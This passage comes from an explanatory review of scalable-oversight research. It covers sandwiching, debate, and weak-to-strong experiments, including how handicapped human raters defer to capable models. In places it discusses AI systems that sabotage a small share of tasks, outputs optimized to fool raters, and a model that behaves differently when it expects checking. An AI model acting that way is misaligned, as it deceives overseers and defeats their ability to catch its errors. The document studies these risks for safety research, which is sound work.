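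It isn't clear that these models believed anything false. They had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to give it up if the debate contained strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction. People who are wrong about supersonic airliners have no such instruction, and they may hold the belief loosely or not have thought about it before.

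Groups of models also behaved unlike groups of people. When the researchers weighted people's votes by confidence, their combined accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No voting or discussion scheme significantly improved the accuracy of models over the whole procedure, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time during discussion but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Several copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for several people, at least when researchers want to know whether errors will cancel out.

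On this evidence, weakened models mostly do not err as people do. But the study's commercial judges were not much weaker than the debaters, the researchers wrote the statements without having specialists check them, and the questions required knowledge rather than long reasoning. With a larger gap on harder tasks, the models' errors might look either more or less like people's.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

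Outside such experiments, an AI system usually gives its own answer, and the person judging it knows that it is often right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this position, using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, three of which it had answered correctly beforehand. People alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but improved it on the questions the model had got wrong.

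The second experiment removed several possible reasons for raters to do poorly. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions with written answers from GPT-4, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%.

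Researching the question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. In law or surgery, a non-expert can easily read for 20 minutes and find plenty of text that agrees with part of the answer, but miss the one rule that settles the question. More time therefore helps raters who are looking for the answer, but it can reassure those who are checking an answer they already believe, which the time-limit experiments wouldn't lead one to expect.

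A further ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them, at 89.6% and 87.5%, beat all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers did harm. Still, the answers gave the people who saw them no visible advantage, even though they were right three times out of four.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. They used the original transcripts and those from a replication with a stronger model. According to the shorter version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that many participants gave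 their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted what the model told them. The reanalysis doesn't cover the debate experiments, some of which also had positive results.

That strategy can produce a good score without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time on any kind of question. Together they score

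0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%,

well above what either would score alone. Yet the person has caught no errors except on questions they could have answered without the model. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 96.5%, and if the model already knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably talk longer about hard questions, so the link between long conversations and wrong answers doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. The pattern also did not appear on QuALITY, where participants had five minutes for a long story. Hardly anyone could have known those answers independently, yet people with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. The handicap was useful here because it removed the knowledge that might have explained the MMLU result, so the QuALITY gain must have come from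 something else, perhaps from checking the model's quotations.

### Ability without a difference in goals

Bowman worried that simple deference would succeed if weak models replaced people. If the weak and strong models are versions of the same assistant and differ only in ability, the weak one's best strategy is to hand the whole task to the strong one. It will then score as well as the strong model, but the researchers will have learned nothing about supervising a system whose aims differ from its supervisor's.

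Researchers can create a conflict by telling the strong model to defend a wrong answer, but Bowman pointed out that this limits them to openly adversarial arrangements such as debate. It also makes success easier to show, because a judge who always agrees with a model defending a randomly assigned answer scores only 50%, and almost any sensible method of questioning will look good by comparison. When the model gives its own answer instead, a judge who always agrees matches the model's score. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published method that has beaten this with human judges and a leading model.

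Neither arrangement includes the case that alignment researchers fear most, a system that is right almost everywhere but misleading where its goals conflict with ours. If such a system did 98% of its tasks well and sabotaged the other 2%, a rater who approved everything would be 98% accurate but have a false positive rate of 100%.

One reader of Bowman's proposal suggested chess as a closer analogy. A weak program could consult a strong one that occasionally recommends a subtly losing move. Researchers could set how often this happened, and the weak program would have to use the advice without knowing when to distrust it. The reader conceded that this is close to learning from a noisy signal and might not capture what Bowman wanted. Another reader thought that debates over exam questions left out the interesting part of sandwiching, which is teaching the stronger party what the weaker one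 wants, because in an exam both already want the right answer.

### Errors that a strong model can copy

The comparison with future systems is harder because there is nothing to measure yet. Researchers can list how their experiments differ from that case and ask in which direction each difference biases the results. Burns and colleagues listed two main differences in their own design, and both suggest that results with weak models are too optimistic.

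A strong model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's, because it has read so much human writing. When Burns and colleagues made the weak label trivial to copy by printing it in the prompt, nearly all of the benefit of a stronger student disappeared. They proposed checking how much this matters by having people with, say, a third-grade education supervise the strongest current models, and comparing the results with those from small-model supervisors.

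*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has already run a narrower test. It asked models to guess bloggers' gender from posts where the gender was on record, a task at which pretrained models are far better than people. Giving a model weak human labels as examples did not bring out its full ability, and neither did the additional training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial one. This is a rare case in which the model is better than people, the labels come from people, and the truth is known. The result supports the pessimistic view, although guessing gender is a peculiar skill and putting labels in a prompt isn't the same as training on them.

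The other difference is in what the strong model learned before it saw any weak labels. In most of the language experiments, people had already written about the subject at the level the model was supposed to reach, so it may only have needed a hint about which of its existing abilities to use. No one will have written down superhuman answers, so an ability that a future system acquires by other means, such as trial and error, may be harder to elicit with weak labels.

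Burns and colleagues' experiment with AlexNet partly avoids this problem, because its students had learned from images without labels and still recovered about half of the gap. But people are good at recognizing what is in a photograph, and pictures of dogs look alike whether or not anyone has labeled them, so we can't learn much from the experiment about abilities that no person has.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) confirms how much depends on pretraining, combining a theoretical analysis with tests on hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in pretraining. Students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and the change was abrupt. In the theory, a student without pretraining gets stuck in the noise of the weak labels, whereas a pretrained student starts close enough to a good solution to overcome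 the supervisor's systematic bias. A small supervisor's labels therefore work because of what the student learned in pretraining. If future models learn more in pretraining, today's results could even be too pessimistic, but this gives no assurance about subjects that their pretraining doesn't cover.

The datasets themselves may also be too clean. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that try to get true answers from a model with no labels at all, or with labels only for easy questions. It added three complications that real tasks are likely to have:

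- a conspicuous feature of the text that has nothing to do with truth
- an unbalanced set of training examples
- questions that the model has no way to answer.

Every method was vulnerable to the conspicuous feature, and some performed worse because of the imbalance. Combining several predictors helped with some features but didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have been overoptimistic. The results for Burns and colleagues' confidence loss may be overoptimistic too, because they tested it on datasets balanced by hand.

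### Missing pages and missing abilities

Kenton and colleagues consider hidden text too narrow a test because a researcher can show raters the text but can't give them an ability they lack. The reader who had suggested handicapping people with time limits and withheld facts had a similar reservation. In the same comment, the reader wrote that those methods don't address the whole problem, because people will eventually have to supervise work for which they lack the right concepts, or which they couldn't understand even after years of study.

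Results are therefore too optimistic if a remedy works by giving raters back what the handicap removed, as when a debater quotes the decisive paragraph.

Yet the handicaps also remove help that real raters would have. A participant with three minutes can't ask for an extension, search the web or call a colleague. The ten people who worked without AI in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had no training in most of the subjects, but with 20 minutes and a search engine they did about as well as GPT-4. Error rates from hurried or uninformed raters probably overestimate the errors on tasks where people can look things up, break the work into parts or run a test, but may underestimate them where none of that is possible.

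### Outputs optimized against the rater

The resemblance also depends on whether the outputs were trained to win approval. In many of the labeling experiments, raters or small models judged fixed questions, so nothing adapted to their weaknesses. In real training the model does adapt to them, and Wen and colleagues found that timed raters approved many more wrong answers after such training. Burns and colleagues didn't train anything with their reward models, but listed doing so as future work.

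Debate experiments have a milder version of the same gap. Carro and colleagues assigned debaters the statements they had to defend, so the results show how judges handle typical false claims. A system that could choose its claims would look for the ones its judge was least able to refute, so judges would do worse against it than they did in these experiments.

In another respect, such experiments can be too harsh. An expert who must argue for a falsehood half the time is more dishonest than any product in ordinary use, so the measured error rate overstates how often people accept false answers today. Whether it also overstates the rate for more capable systems depends on how training affects them, which a study of current models can't show.

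### Questions with known answers

These experiments count a rating as an error when it differs from a reference label, so they need tasks with correct answers, such as saying what happens in a story or whether a program passes its tests. Developers also ask raters which of two replies is kinder, or whether an assistant should refuse a request. On those questions, raters may disagree with the reference without either being wrong.

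A reader of Cotra's post thought that training a model to give moral advice would require conceptual progress that medical advice would not. Cotra replied that she expected this to depend on whether evaluators can tell what is going on, rather than on whether the question is moral. The reader then gave the example of abortion. If the less expert group mostly opposes it and the more expert group mostly supports its legality, a sandwiching experiment would treat the first group's opinion as an error and look for a way to train a model not to share it. A different reader argued that people rarely debate the values that matter most for safety, because everyone shares them. Someone who asks for a power plant design doesn't think to add that the plant shouldn't be easy to turn into a bomb. Cases like this do have a right answer, and experiments with known answers can represent them reasonably well.

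Contested questions present another difficulty besides a shortage of reference labels. Much of the work on weak supervisors tries to make the student overrule them, which is good when they are wrong about a fact but bad when they are expressing a preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a deliberately silly example. The researchers pretended to like poems about the sun, marked the poem that mentioned it as the better one in each pair, and asked a model to find the better poems without any labels. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing it knew about poetry could reveal that preference. A model has to get such information from people, including people whose factual judgment is poor. The methods tested in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* were also often overconfident on questions about what is right.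 Results from factual tasks are therefore likely to overstate how well these methods work on questions about values.

### Knowing that the handicap exists

Experimenters choose the handicap, know where it applies and can remove it, so they can tune a method using reference labels that nobody would have for a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues used such labels to decide when to stop training, and Jain and colleagues used them to help choose a confidence threshold.

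The raters often know about the handicap too. Bowman and colleagues' hurried participants, for example, knew that they were mostly guessing, whereas people who lack a concept have no such warning. Confidence was still useful in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where judgments that people made with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. But Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became surer of wrong answers as they worked. Recchia and colleagues also warn that evaluators may trust a system before seeing any of its output, just because they know it is very capable. If so, handicapped raters' doubts are a better guide to their errors than future raters' doubts will be.

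However, researchers deliberately picked QuALITY's hard questions and tempting wrong answers, so the error rates overestimate how often raters would be wrong across their whole job, which includes many easier cases.

### The dispute over sandwiching

Before anyone had run such an experiment, people disagreed about how much it could show. Cotra argued in 2021 that engineers learn by building prototypes, and that researchers should likewise practice on models that already know more than some of the people supervising them. That way, they would encounter serious problems while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm. She also hoped the methods would carry over to superhuman models. If one set of tools let less capable people match more capable ones in several domains and at several levels of ability, without help from the experts, she saw no particular reason for the tools to stop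 working when models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft and gave several reasons why a method that worked in an experiment might fail with a much smarter system. The experiment might have used a system too weak to model human psychology in detail, applied only a little optimization, and tested the result under the same conditions as the training. The method could depend on any of these conditions, and all of them might change. He still saw value in building a system that avoids fooling easily fooled people while others who are harder to fool check the result, provided that researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system. He objected to announcing success without listing the conditions it might depend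 on. He also thought that finding out what a model is thinking was the more important problem, and that sandwiching was a different project.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, expected most of the effort to go into task-specific engineering. Making a model give good medical advice takes a lot of work unrelated to alignment, and he would rather researchers directly studied how to get truthful answers. Cotra replied that a project about honesty might end up correcting mistakes people can easily notice, whereas she wanted cases where the model adds to what people know. Hubinger said this made him more convinced of her idea, though he still worried about useless product engineering.

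The most pessimistic reader gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve sandwiching in a way that works across domains without major conceptual progress. The reader compared sandwiching to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice, the result is usually worse than what an owner with legal training would produce. The reader also feared that the most impressive demonstrations would avoid the hard part. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, and that it could be anything from fairly easy to very hard.

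In another exchange, one researcher preferred small, artificial models of a problem because a success at full scale can have so many causes that it hardly confirms the idea behind it. Cotra thought that practice on realistic problems was more likely to carry over. Deliberately handicapping real people is a compromise between these positions. It isolates one cause, as the researcher wanted, but replaces the natural gaps Cotra had in mind with an artificial one.

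Later experiments have tested some of Yudkowsky's conditions. When Gao and colleagues increased the amount of optimization, the true score eventually fell. When Jeon and colleagues changed the data, students often did worse than their supervisors. Yudkowsky was right that success under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee success under another. But measuring the damage required experiments with known answers, which supports Cotra's case. Yudkowsky's remaining condition is much harder to test. A system that understood its evaluators well enough might behave differently when it expected someone to check its work, and someone could check the work in all of these experiments. Cotra acknowledged that her suggested projects weren't designed to expose this behavior, and hoped that milder forms would appear early enough to study.

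### What each handicap represents

The handicaps reproduce different parts of the problem of judging superhuman systems. The last row shows what researchers gain and lose by using a gap that already exists, which is not a handicap in the sense used here.

| Handicap | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Raters who see only part of what a system did, and evidence that someone has selected for them | Work that raters can see in full but can't follow |
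| Time limit | Hurried rating, and reliance on shortcuts that a trained model can exploit | Errors that remain however long raters look, and false confidence that grows with research |
| Weaker model as labeler | Lower ability, with systematic errors that researchers can study in large numbers | Human errors, which a strong model may copy more easily, and a conflict of goals |
| Model instructed to hold a false belief | A judge who resists contrary arguments | How people acquire beliefs and give them up |
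| Errors that follow a written rule | The effect of a particular pattern of errors on training | Whether real raters make errors in that pattern |
| None: ordinary non-experts | Real ignorance and real misconceptions | A way to remove the gap and confirm that it caused the errors |
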